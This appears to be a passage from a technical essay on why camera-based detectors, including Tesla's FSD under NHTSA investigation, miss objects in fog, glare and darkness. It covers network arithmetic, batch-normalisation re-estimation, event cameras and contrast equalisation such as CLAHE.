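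How noticeable the alert is also matters. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how this affected drivers. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, because people learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds unnecessarily. NHTSA has separately asked what Tesla did to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more missed detections. Setting a detector's threshold involves the same trade-off between false and missed detections.

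NHTSA asks Tesla to justify or correct 15 public statements by the company or its chief executive, Elon Musk. One is Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over in fog, even when a yellow alert appears.

### What photon counting could recover

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had a "direct photon-counting" capability that, as NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts it, "eliminates the degradation" caused by glare. The NHTSA document is the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) explains that the networks receive raw photon counts instead of a finished picture. By this account, the new part is how the data reaches the networks, and the sensor itself may be ordinary.

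In an ordinary camera, an image signal processor turns the sensor's readings into a picture for people to look at. It compresses a wide range of light levels into a narrow one, and the brightest and darkest areas lose detail. Suppose a sensor records values up to 4,095, and the processor divides each value by 4 and caps the result at 255. The table uses invented values to show how this processor changes the readings for a vehicle and the background behind it.

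| Situation | Sensor: vehicle, background | Picture: vehicle, background | Would unprocessed data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare within the sensor's range | 2,000, 3,000 | 255, 255 | Yes |
| Glare beyond the sensor's range | 4,095, 4,095 | 255, 255 | No |
| Dense fog | 599, 600 | 150, 150 | Hardly |

In moderate glare, the vehicle is clear in the sensor data but missing from the picture made from it. A network that receives the sensor data could therefore find the vehicle, so Tesla's argument is sound in this case. In stronger glare, the sensor clips the values for both the vehicle and its background, and only a new measurement, such as a shorter exposure, could separate them.

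The fog in the table lets through 0.5% of the light from the vehicle. If each unit is one photon, shot noise in a single pixel is about 24 units, while the difference to be detected is 1. Reducing the noise to a fifth of that difference would require averaging about 15,000 pixels, and a distant car covers far fewer. In thinner fog the difference is larger, and the finer steps of the sensor data might help. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, concerns only glare, so even if it is correct, it doesn't explain the crashes in fog and dust.

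Musk's public evidence is a pair of images he posted on 9 May 2026. One shows a road washed out by glare, and the other, produced by Tesla's software, shows cars and lane markings clearly. If both came from the same exposure, they show that the sensor captured detail that the ordinary picture lost. They don't show how often this happens or how many more vehicles FSD detects as a result. Researchers have measured such effects for other detectors by training them on unprocessed sensor data, but Tesla's own evidence is confidential. The company gave NHTSA a presentation on the subject in July 2025 and asked the agency not to release the marked material, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025).

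NHTSA has now asked for a technical description, the results of all tests in reduced visibility, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. The crash assessments are the most useful of these, because they would connect the claim to the crashes under investigation. Tesla's three-in-nine estimate does not, because it is about the update to degradation detection.

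NHTSA also asks which hardware and software versions can use photon counting. The investigation covers cars built since 2016, which have several generations of cameras and computers. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Musk admitted that cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 lack the hardware to drive without supervision. His admission doesn't settle whether those cars can use unprocessed data, but an improvement in new cars may not reach older ones.

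Tesla may also have changed the trigger levels of its warnings when it introduced photon counting. If perception now copes with moderate glare, an alert tuned to the old images will sound too often, so raising its trigger level makes sense. But the higher level could also suppress alerts in fog, where perception may be no better than before.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Musk argues that because people drive with eyes and a brain, cameras and neural networks are the only way to a general solution for self-driving. He also says that radar made the system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying he turned it off because it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio once vision had become good enough. The argument against radar has some force. A conventional car radar measures distance and speed well but direction poorly,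 so a sign above the road can resemble an obstacle in it. If the camera shows a clear road and the radar indicates an obstacle, the software has to decide which to trust, and a wrong choice means a missed obstacle or needless braking.

In messages published by the editor of Electrek, an outlet critical of Tesla's approach, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but added that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available, and reports that Tesla's engineers had warned Musk about crashes when rain or sun blinds the cameras. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the radar on the market is good enough.

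Jalopnik argues that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. This is largely right for radar, whose waves are a few millimetres long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, and pass through fog with little scattering. But Jalopnik overstates how well lidar performs. Lidar works well in glare because it supplies its own light, but it loses range in fog, as cameras do.

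A different kind of sensor can also help detect silent failures. If the radar detects a solid object and the camera detects nothing, the conflict is a sign that something may be wrong. Musk describes this conflict as noise. Its value depends on how often a real obstacle causes it, and neither side has published that figure for Tesla's cars.

Tesla's best public evidence is its overall safety record. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's figures for twelve months in North America. Teslas had one serious collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 2.0 million when driven manually with active safety features on. Tesla fairly counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. But the FSD figure includes the effect of a supervising driver who may step in, and drivers may choose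 easier roads for FSD. The figures also average over all weather, so they could look just as good if FSD did badly in the small share of miles with dense fog or low sun.

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system in the nine crashes. Electrek concedes that it does not know the contents, but infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. NHTSA has requested the tests and messages behind the document, but has not alleged that leaving out radar is a defect. If the agency seeks a recall for the defect it now alleges, Tesla could try to satisfy it with earlier and clearer alerts, which would not change the system's perception in fog.

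## What a change of contrast does inside a network

The public record does not show what happens inside Tesla's networks when fog or glare makes the road look pale. But the arithmetic of a very small detector shows how a fainter image can produce an empty list of detections, and experiments on larger networks show how far the same arithmetic applies to them.

### A detector with one adjustable number

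The scores in the earlier example of a person near a bush came from a toy detector. For the box on the person it computes

score = sigmoid(6a − 4), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and a is the contrast of the image relative to daylight. The term 6a is the evidence for a person, a weighted sum of features that shrinks in proportion to the contrast. The offset of −4 encodes the fact that most places in an image hold no object. With no evidence at all, the score is sigmoid(−4) = 0.018, or about one place in 55. For the bush the evidence is only 2a, and the offset is the same.

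| Contrast a | 6a − 4 | Score of the person | Score of the bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the detector no longer lists the person when the contrast falls below 0.53. Low contrast produces "background" and high contrast produces more confidence, but neither produces "unsure". The score passes through 0.5 at a = 0.67 but keeps falling as the image fades. A score of 0.08, read as a probability, means the place is 92% likely to be empty.

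Doubling the contrast raises the detector's confidence to near certainty, although the scene contains no more evidence than before. It also raises the bush's score above the threshold. So a correction that overshoots can add false alarms, even in a detector this simple.

### Why the evidence shrinks with the contrast

A real network has many layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, adds a fixed number called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

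ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

If a is positive, ReLU(at) = a · ReLU(t). Weighted sums scale in the same way, so in a ReLU network f without biases, multiplying the input x by a multiplies every layer's output by a, and f(ax) = a · f(x).

As contrast fell, such a network's score would move toward 0.5, which rightly indicates uncertainty. Suppose its raw output for the person is 2 in daylight, which gives the same score as the toy, 0.88. At half the contrast the output is 1 and the score 0.73, at a quarter they are 0.5 and 0.62, and with no contrast the score is 0.5. The toy fails silently because its offset lowers the score of a faint person until the person is treated as absent.

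Biases inside the network make the response uneven. A unit that computes max(0, 3x − 1) gives 2 for an input of 1, but only 0.5 for an input of 0.5 and nothing for 0.25. Halving the input cuts the output to a quarter, and halving it again switches the unit off. With a bias of +1 instead, the outputs are 4, 2.5 and 1.75, so that unit hardly reacts to the fading. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, summarise this for a whole network. The space of possible images divides into regions, and inside each region the output is

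f(x) = Vx + c

where V and c are constant and c comes only from the biases. As x shrinks, Vx shrinks and c stays. Units also switch on or off along the way, which moves the image into a new region with a different V and c. The output of a real network therefore follows a chain of straight pieces, where the toy has a single line inside its sigmoid.

Lowering contrast pulls every pixel towards the mean of the image but leaves the mean unchanged. The weights of a unit that responds to edges add up to zero, so the mean cancels out and the unit's response, before any bias, scales exactly with a. Other units keep the part of their response that comes from the mean. Dimming the light is closer to pure scaling, because it multiplies all pixel values by one factor. At the darkest level of the drone benchmark, that factor is 0.24 on the compressed scale of an image file, if one ignores the added noise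 and the blue shift. The toy's score for the person would then be 0.07.

Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the features and divide by their spread. Some types, such as layer, group and instance normalisation, compute the mean and spread from the image being processed. If the features are half as strong, their spread is also halved, so dividing by it cancels the change. This works for a uniform loss of contrast but not for a shadow over part of the image. Batch normalisation, which is very common in image networks, normally uses a mean and spread stored during training, so it doesn't cancel the change and acts like another bias.

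### Growing certainty at high contrast

Hein and colleagues proved a general version of the toy's behaviour at a = 2. Their theorem applies to ReLU classifiers with a softmax output, which turns the raw outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. For almost any input x, the classifier's confidence in some class approaches 1 as x is multiplied by an ever larger number α.

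The proof uses the fact that, beyond some point, all larger multiples αx lie in the same region, where the output is αVx + c. The gap between two classes then grows linearly with α. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 8 gives it 0.9997. The theorem requires only a mild condition, that no two classes respond identically within a region. Dividing all outputs by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, cannot expose such inputs, because the gap still grows without limit.

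This is a property of the architecture, not of learning in general. Hein and colleagues show that a network that scores images by their distance from stored examples gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an image is far from its training data. They also made ReLU networks less confident on noise images by training them to be unsure about such images.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be multiplied without limit. If the pixels range from 0.2 to 0.8 around a mean of 0.5, the contrast can rise by a factor of only 1.67 before the extremes clip. Darkening moves an image in the opposite direction, towards zero, where the biases dominate the network's output. The theorem may help to explain confident mistakes after heavy contrast stretching, but it does not explain why detectors miss people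 at dusk.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs that occur in practice. They trained models on eight datasets and tested them on noisy, blurred or sketched versions, other styles of picture, and skin images from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate simple model to tell it apart from the training set.

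The less familiar the inputs were, the closer the outputs came to a single constant, roughly the answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each. A classifier whose outputs move toward this constant becomes less confident, the opposite of what happens in the theorem above. The results are compatible because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, while Kang and colleagues used images with ordinary pixel values.

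Kang and colleagues traced the drift to features that shrink on the way through the network. Trained weights respond strongly to a small set of feature combinations that occur in training images. The features of an unfamiliar image partly fall outside this set, so each layer passes on less of them. The loss accumulates until the output depends mainly on the biases. When they replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the constant answer. They found the same shrinking in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. Features can therefore shrink inside a network even when the image is not fainter, whereas in the toy they shrink only because the input does.

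The pattern has exceptions. When photographs were blurred, a model that estimates people's ages drifted towards its constant, but impulse noise produced stronger features and higher age estimates. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Predictions on images deliberately altered to fool a network also moved away from the constant. The researchers give no rule for which changes cause the drift, so the result for a dark and grainy photograph is hard to predict.

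Whether the drift is safe depends on the action that the constant answer leads to. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any one of ten classes is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5, so a network that always predicts the average rewards will abstain. As the researchers added noise to the images, their network abstained more and more often. A standard classifier on the same task almost never abstained, because in its training the right answer was always one of the classes.

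For a detector, the constant answer is probably "background". If one in 55 candidate locations contains an object, the best constant score is 1/55, or 0.018, which corresponds to the toy's offset of −4. Every threshold in the drone benchmark was at least 0.30, so a detector that drifts to this constant reports no objects. This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not test detectors. The constant also depends on how the detector is trained. If a quarter of the training regions contain objects, the constant is 0.25, just below 0.30.

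The drone results only partly support this inference. In low light, the boxes vanished instead of drifting off the people, as the inference predicts. But on water with strong glare, Faster R-CNN produced many false boxes, so "background" cannot be the default for every unfamiliar image. A direct test would be to record the scores of all candidates before thresholding as the contrast falls, and compare them with the output for features set to zero.

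### The absence of familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, reached a similar account from a different problem. Researchers often use a classifier's highest raw score to spot kinds of objects it was never trained on, since these tend to score low. The hypothesis is that this works mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects anything new.

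In one of their networks, an image of a known class strongly activated about 10 features on average, and an image of a novel class about 6. For the image that another network scored as most novel, the score dropped by about 7.5 in total. Features that normally respond to the object accounted for 6.2 of this drop. Another 1.1 came from features that become active when a pattern is missing and lower the class's score. A network can produce such a feature by subtracting a pattern's response from a positive bias, so fading an image does not weaken every feature.

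The test closest to a loss of contrast used blur. Dietterich and Guyer blurred the object in images of known classes, left the background sharp, and measured how well the score still separated known from novel objects. The probability that a random known image scored higher than a random novel one fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

If the hypothesis also holds for detectors, a low score has at least three possible causes: an empty place, an object of an unknown kind, or a person in poor light. A user could not tell which from the score alone. But Dietterich and Guyer worked with classifiers, and blur, unlike a uniform loss of contrast, removes fine detail.

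The hypothesis also doesn't mean that everything unfamiliar gets a low score. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier mistakes new categories for similar known ones with high confidence. The paper is about new kinds of object, not new lighting, but a bush shaped like a crouching person could cause the same kind of error.

### Batch normalisation and its stored statistics

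Batch normalisation rescales each channel, which is the map of one feature's values across the image. For a value x it computes

y = γ · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch of images, over all positions. It also keeps running averages, and after training it uses these stored values for every image. This makes the output for one image independent of the others, but it ties the network to the brightness and contrast of its training set.

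In daylight, a channel that responds to people might have a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2, and a value of 8 where a person stands. This example assumes that the values shrink in proportion to the contrast, and that γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0.

| Contrast | Value at the person | Mean and standard deviation now | Output with stored statistics | Output with new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
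| 0.5 | 4 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 and 0.5 | −1 | 2 |

At half the contrast, the person's value equals the old average, so normalizing with the stored statistics gives 0. At a quarter, it gives −1, which the ReLU that usually follows changes to 0. The next layer therefore receives 0 in both cases, even though the person is still the strongest point in the channel, two standard deviations above the new mean. Recomputing the statistics from the faint images restores the original value without changing the learned weights, but it would also amplify noise, which does not fade with the scene.

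### Re-estimating the statistics on shifted images

Three groups tested this repair in 2020, mostly on ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs with 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, brightness and contrast, each at five severities. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues) replaced the stored statistics with those of the corrupted images, separately for each corruption and severity. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues) computed new statistics for every batch during use, and also measured calibration. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues) found that about 32 images were enough for most of the gain.

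The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. ImageNet-v2 is a newly collected test set without corruptions, and ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

| Study and test images | Accuracy, stored | Accuracy, new | Calibration error, stored | Calibration error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 50.7% | – | – |
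| Schneider and colleagues, ImageNet-C in batches of 8 | 39.2% | 48.6% | – | – |
| Benz and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 48.7% | – | – |
| Schneider and colleagues, ImageNet-C with corruptions mixed | 38.9% | 39.1% | – | – |
| Nado and colleagues, ImageNet-v2 | 62.0% | 58.3% | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| Nado and colleagues, ImageNet-A | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.407 | 0.290 |

All rows are for a ResNet-50 except the last, which is for a DenseNet-121. The gain of 11.5 points on ImageNet-C is large for a change that needs no labels or retraining. Schneider and colleagues argue that it could not occur if the corruption had destroyed the features the network relies on, so at least this part of the loss was due to mismatch rather than information loss. But a ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so the repair recovers less than a third of the drop in accuracy. The rest could be information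 loss or mismatch that a new mean and variance cannot fix.

Networks that normalise each image by itself did not do better than networks using batch normalisation with new statistics. On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues report a mean corruption error of 72.4 for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. With batch normalisation, the error was 76.7 with stored statistics and 62.2 with new ones. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are much more varied than a uniform loss of contrast, which is the one change that per-image normalisation should cancel.

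Nado and colleagues also found that new statistics improved calibration at every level of corruption on ImageNet-C. The networks were somewhat less confident and, at a given confidence, more often right. On ImageNet-v2, where the stored statistics still fit, the new statistics lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points but still improved calibration. Better calibration therefore does not show that new statistics have helped a model recognise more images correctly.

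A drone or car usually needs an answer for each frame, and single images are a difficult case. Schneider and colleagues blend the two sets of statistics:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_new

and likewise for the variance, where n is the number of new images and N sets the weight of the old ones. With one new image and N = 16, the new image gets a weight of 1/17, and the mean corruption error falls from 76.7 to 71.4. With N = 1 it gets half the weight, and the error rises to 117.8, much worse than with no repair.

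One workaround is to collect the statistics once and reuse them. Nado and colleagues took them from the first batch of images with each corruption, used them for all later batches, and lost little of the benefit. A search drone could do the same with its first frames at dusk, provided the light and terrain stay similar.

The distance between the stored and new statistics could also serve as a warning, and measuring it requires no labels. Schneider and colleagues found that, within a family of corruptions, this distance rose almost linearly with the error rate. But if a network only replaces its statistics, the user gets no sign that anything was wrong.

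### Limits of re-estimation

The main limit, shown in the row for mixed corruptions, is that one mean and one variance fit none of the images well when a batch contains dark, blurred and foggy ones. Nado and colleagues still found better calibration with up to 19 corruptions in a batch, so the outcome depends partly on which measure is used. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) traces the poor results of existing methods on mixed streams to the batch normalisation layer, and proposes dividing the stream into groups and normalising each separately.

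*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds two more causes of failure: batches that are too small and batches with an unusual mix of classes. Unusual mixes would be common in a search. When a drone flies over dense forest at dusk, the batch statistics reflect the trees as well as the light, so normalising with them removes part of what distinguishes trees from other things. Small batches are less of a problem for a detector, because one large image supplies thousands of positions per channel. But those positions all come from the same scene, so they don't reduce the bias from an unusual mix of classes.

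Extensive pre-training can make the repair useless. Schneider and colleagues tested two networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. New statistics barely changed the smaller network's error, from 51.7 to 51.6, and raised the larger one's from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found that the repair worsened accuracy and calibration in a network pre-trained on 300 million images. They suspect that such a large collection already contains images similar to the corrupted ones.

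Researchers still use this method but have not found it sufficient. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that updated statistics still gave better overall results than fixed ones. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, notes that moving averages help with small batches, but that a mean and a variance may be too simple to represent conditions that keep changing. It also calls for methods that work with any type of model, since a network without batch normalisation has no such statistics to update.

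Some newer methods also adjust the network using its own predictions on the new images, often only the confident ones. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that this can include predictions that are confident but wrong. Their method instead pulls each image's features towards a fixed direction for the predicted class, and they derive that direction from the trained model. It had the highest mean accuracy for single images in all 16 combinations of network and test procedure that they tried. However, these networks were classifiers, which always predict a class, whereas a detector that misses a person has no prediction for that person to learn from.

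### Darkness in the features of event-camera detectors

A network's features may carry information about the lighting that never reaches its output. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, looked for such information in detectors for event cameras. Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal independently, rather than as part of a full image, whenever the logarithm of its brightness changes by more than a set amount. If the light falls to a fraction g of its original level, the logarithm of every brightness shifts by log g, and the differences between moments stay the same. The sensor thus removes much of the scaling before the network receives any data.

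Accordingly, darkness itself had little effect on these event detectors. Feng and Zhou analysed about 52,000 objects in road scenes and separated the effects of brightness, speed and size. An increase of one standard deviation in brightness multiplied the odds of detection by about 1.09 for the event detectors and by 1.35 for a YOLO detector on ordinary colour images. Speed and size mattered more for both. In a simulation with 7 stops less light, the colour detector kept 18% of its average precision. The best event detector, EvRT-DETR, kept 77% if the darkness only removed events, and 33% if the sensor noise stayed at its daytime level.

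The event detectors did find fewer objects at night. EvRT-DETR found 66% of slow, medium-sized objects in low light and 83% in good light. But these figures come from different scenes, and the simulation suggests that weak signals mixed with noise reduce detection more than low brightness itself does.

Feng and Zhou then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives only a network's internal features, to tell dark frames from well-lit ones. On the features of SMamba, another event detector, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88 to 0.90. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on dark and well-lit frames, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that received only the number of events reached 0.67. The features therefore carry more information about darkness, or something that goes with it, than the event count does. Feng and Zhou tested each probe on recordings it had not trained on,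 which rules out simple memorisation. But night streets also differ from day streets in their traffic and lamps, so the probe may be detecting those differences instead of darkness itself.

They also tried to use this information to correct the features of the dark frames, by adding the average difference between the features of well-lit and dark frames, but detection did not improve. This is unsurprising if darkness itself did not make the detectors miss objects. It also shows that a property can be easy to read from the features without causing the errors.

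Feng and Zhou did not probe the detector on images from ordinary cameras, where darkness reaches the network as smaller pixel values, so their result does not carry over directly. In those images, the average pixel value already indicates darkness well. It would be more useful to know whether one can tell from the features that the detector has missed someone, and a probe trained to recognise darkness does not show that.

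## Contrast equalisation in front of an unchanged detector

Repairing the features inside a network requires access to its layers. A team that has only a finished detector can still change its input images, and the least demanding way is to adjust their pixel values to a standard range or distribution. This takes about a millisecond per frame on a graphics card and requires no labels or changes to the weights. It exactly reverses some lighting changes, but it also amplifies noise and alters images that needed no correction.

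### Linear normalisation

Linear normalisation subtracts the mean m of an image from each pixel x and divides by the standard deviation s. For a frozen detector, the result should then take on the mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀ of the training images:

y = m₀ + s₀ · (x − m)/s

Suppose a change of light turns every pixel x into ax + b, with a positive gain a and an offset b. The mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes as, so

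(ax + b − am − b)/(as) = (x − m)/s

and the change cancels exactly. In the earlier table of four pixels, halved contrast, one stop less exposure and uniform haze all become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before rescaling, the same as the original. The overexposed version becomes −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82, with the two clipped pixels still equal. Rounding sets a similar limit. At one twentieth of the light, the values 100 and 105 both round to 5.

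Many detectors already normalise their input, but with fixed numbers from the training set, so this step cancels nothing.

Normalising with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole image can also create a mismatch. If the ground has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a person at 140 stands out by 2 standard deviations. If glare at 250 then covers a third of the frame, the overall standard deviation rises to about 73, and the person stands out from the ground by only 0.55. Normalisation has cut the person's contrast to about a quarter, even though the light on them has not changed.

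### Histogram equalisation

Histogram equalisation does not assume a single gain and offset. It uses only the order of the pixel values. The method counts the pixels at each brightness level, which gives the histogram h, and adds up the counts from dark to bright. This cumulative curve, scaled to the available range, becomes the mapping from old values to new ones:

T(v) = (B − 1)/N · Σ h(u), summed over all levels u ≤ v

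where N is the number of pixels and B the number of levels, usually 256. A pixel at least as bright as 70% of the image ends up about 70% of the way up the scale. Any change of light that preserves the order of the pixels therefore cancels, apart from rounding, even if it follows a curve instead of a straight line.

The drawback of equalisation is that it gives most of the new range to brightness levels that are common in the image. Suppose a person fills 0.1% of a drone photograph and is brighter than everything else in it. Equalisation then makes the person only about a quarter of a level brighter than the brightest ground (0.1% of 255 levels). One reason to equalise an image in tiles is that the person fills more of a tile than of the whole image. In a tile with one sixty-fourth of the area, the same person would fill 6.4% of the pixels and get about 16 levels.

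### CLAHE step by step

Equalising each piece separately has its own problem. In a patch of plain ground or sky, nearly all pixels have similar values, and equalisation stretches the slight noise among them across the whole range. CLAHE limits this stretching. For tiles of n pixels and a clip limit C, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a grid of tiles, typically eight across and eight down.
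2. Count the pixels at each level in each tile to get the histogram h(v).
3. Cap every count at L = C · n/B, and add up the excess, S = Σ max(0, h(v) − L).
4. Share the excess equally among all levels: h′(v) = min(h(v), L) + S/B.
5. Build the tile's mapping from the cumulative curve: T(v) = (B − 1)/n · Σ h′(u), summed over u ≤ v.
6. Blend the mappings of the nearest tiles at each pixel, weighted by distance to the tile centres, so that no seams appear.

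The table shows ordinary equalisation and CLAHE applied to one dark tile, before any blending. The tile has 64 pixels and 8 levels, and the clip limit is 2, so the cap is 2 · 64/8 = 16.

| Level | Pixels | After capping and sharing | New value, equalisation | New value, CLAHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 36 | 18.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 14.5 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
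| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Equalisation stretches the step between levels 0 and 1 to 3.9 levels, and CLAHE stretches it to 2.0. With a clip limit of C, CLAHE can amplify a local difference at most about C + 1 times, because a capped level holds C · n/B pixels plus at most n/B from the shared excess. The guide to OpenCV, a widely used open-source image library, gives a default clip limit of 40, which hardly restrains the amplification.

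In these formulas, n is the number of pixels in a tile. The formula in *IA-CLAHE* (Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of tiles instead. This is probably a slip in the notation, because with 64 tiles and 256 levels, a clip limit of 2 would cap each count at half a pixel. The OpenCV source code quoted by Pepper (2013), in *CLAHE is not consistent with variable image size*, uses the tile's area.

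Pepper also points out that OpenCV's tile setting controls the number of tiles, not their size, so the same settings act differently on large and small images. With an 8×8 grid, a 608×608 image has tiles of 5,776 pixels, or about 23 per brightness level. A 224×224 image has tiles of 784 pixels, or about 3 per level, so the mapping depends heavily on the details of each tile.

### What amplification does to noise

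*AdaFuse-Det* (2026) describes a detector that combines an ordinary camera with an event camera. The paper models a dark image as I = γI* + N, where I* is the clean image, γ the share of light left and N the sensor noise, and uses CLAHE to "partially invert" this. The inversion can only be partial because any gain applied to I also multiplies N.

In a hypothetical image, a person has a value of 140 against ground at 100, on a scale proportional to light, with noise of 4 in each pixel. The light falls to one twentieth, a loss of 4.3 stops, close to the darkest level of the drone benchmark. The result depends on whether the noise is read noise, which stays fixed, or shot noise, which shrinks with the square root of the light.

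| Situation | Difference between person and ground | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| One twentieth of the light, fixed noise | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| The same, multiplied by 20 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| One twentieth of the light, shot noise only | 2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| The same, multiplied by 20 | 40 | 18 | 2.2 |

Multiplying by 20 restores the difference to 40 but raises the fixed noise to 80. The brightened image has daylight levels, but a single pixel still carries as little information about the person as it did in the dark. Averaging neighbouring pixels would improve the ratio of difference to noise, but the detector could in principle do this with the dark image too.

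Linear normalisation would multiply the dark image by less than the factor of 20 needed to restore its contrast. If the scene has a standard deviation of 20 in daylight and 1 in the dark, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in both, the totals are √(20² + 4²) ≈ 20.4 and √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1, and most of the dark total is noise. Normalisation matches these totals, so it multiplies the dark image by only about 5, and the person ends up 10 levels above the ground instead of 40. CLAHE with a clip limit of 2 would increase the original difference of 2 levels to at most 6. A frozen detector therefore receives an image that is noisier and fainter than those it was trained on.

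### Tests with fixed models

Otsuka and colleagues at the electronics company NEC tested how much these methods help models that stay fixed. They also proposed their own method, IA-CLAHE, in which a network with only 211 parameters chooses a clip limit for each tile. They trained the network to restore professionally retouched photographs whose brightness they had compressed and shifted. The training used no night scenes or object labels.

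The classifier is a ResNet-18 trained only on the daytime part of CODaN, a ten-class photograph dataset with 3,000 daytime and 3,000 nighttime test images. The detector is a YOLOv3u trained on COCO. Otsuka and colleagues ran it on ExDark, which contains 7,363 photographs taken in low light, and on DAWN, which contains 1,000 taken in fog, rain, sand and snow. In the table, 1×1 means one mapping for the whole image, and 8×8 means the image is divided into 64 tiles.

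| Preprocessing | CODaN day, accuracy | CODaN night, accuracy | ExDark, mAP | DAWN, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 50.1% | 0.705 | 0.671 |
| Histogram equalisation | 77.5% | 51.6% | 0.680 | 0.644 |
| CLAHE, 1×1 | 77.7% | 52.2% | 0.684 | 0.669 |
| CLAHE, 8×8 | 66.8% | 47.1% | 0.682 | 0.670 |
| IA-CLAHE, 1×1 | 80.4% | 60.3% | 0.709 | 0.674 |
| IA-CLAHE, 8×8 | 78.7% | 58.9% | 0.711 | 0.686 |

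Ordinary CLAHE with an 8×8 grid of tiles made the classifier worse by day and by night. If Otsuka and colleagues equalised the images after shrinking them to 224 by 224 pixels, each tile had only 784 pixels, which may explain much of the decline. They attribute it to separate tiles treating parts of the same object differently, since a single object often fills a CODaN image. The finer grid worked better for IA-CLAHE on detection images, which contain several objects in different light.

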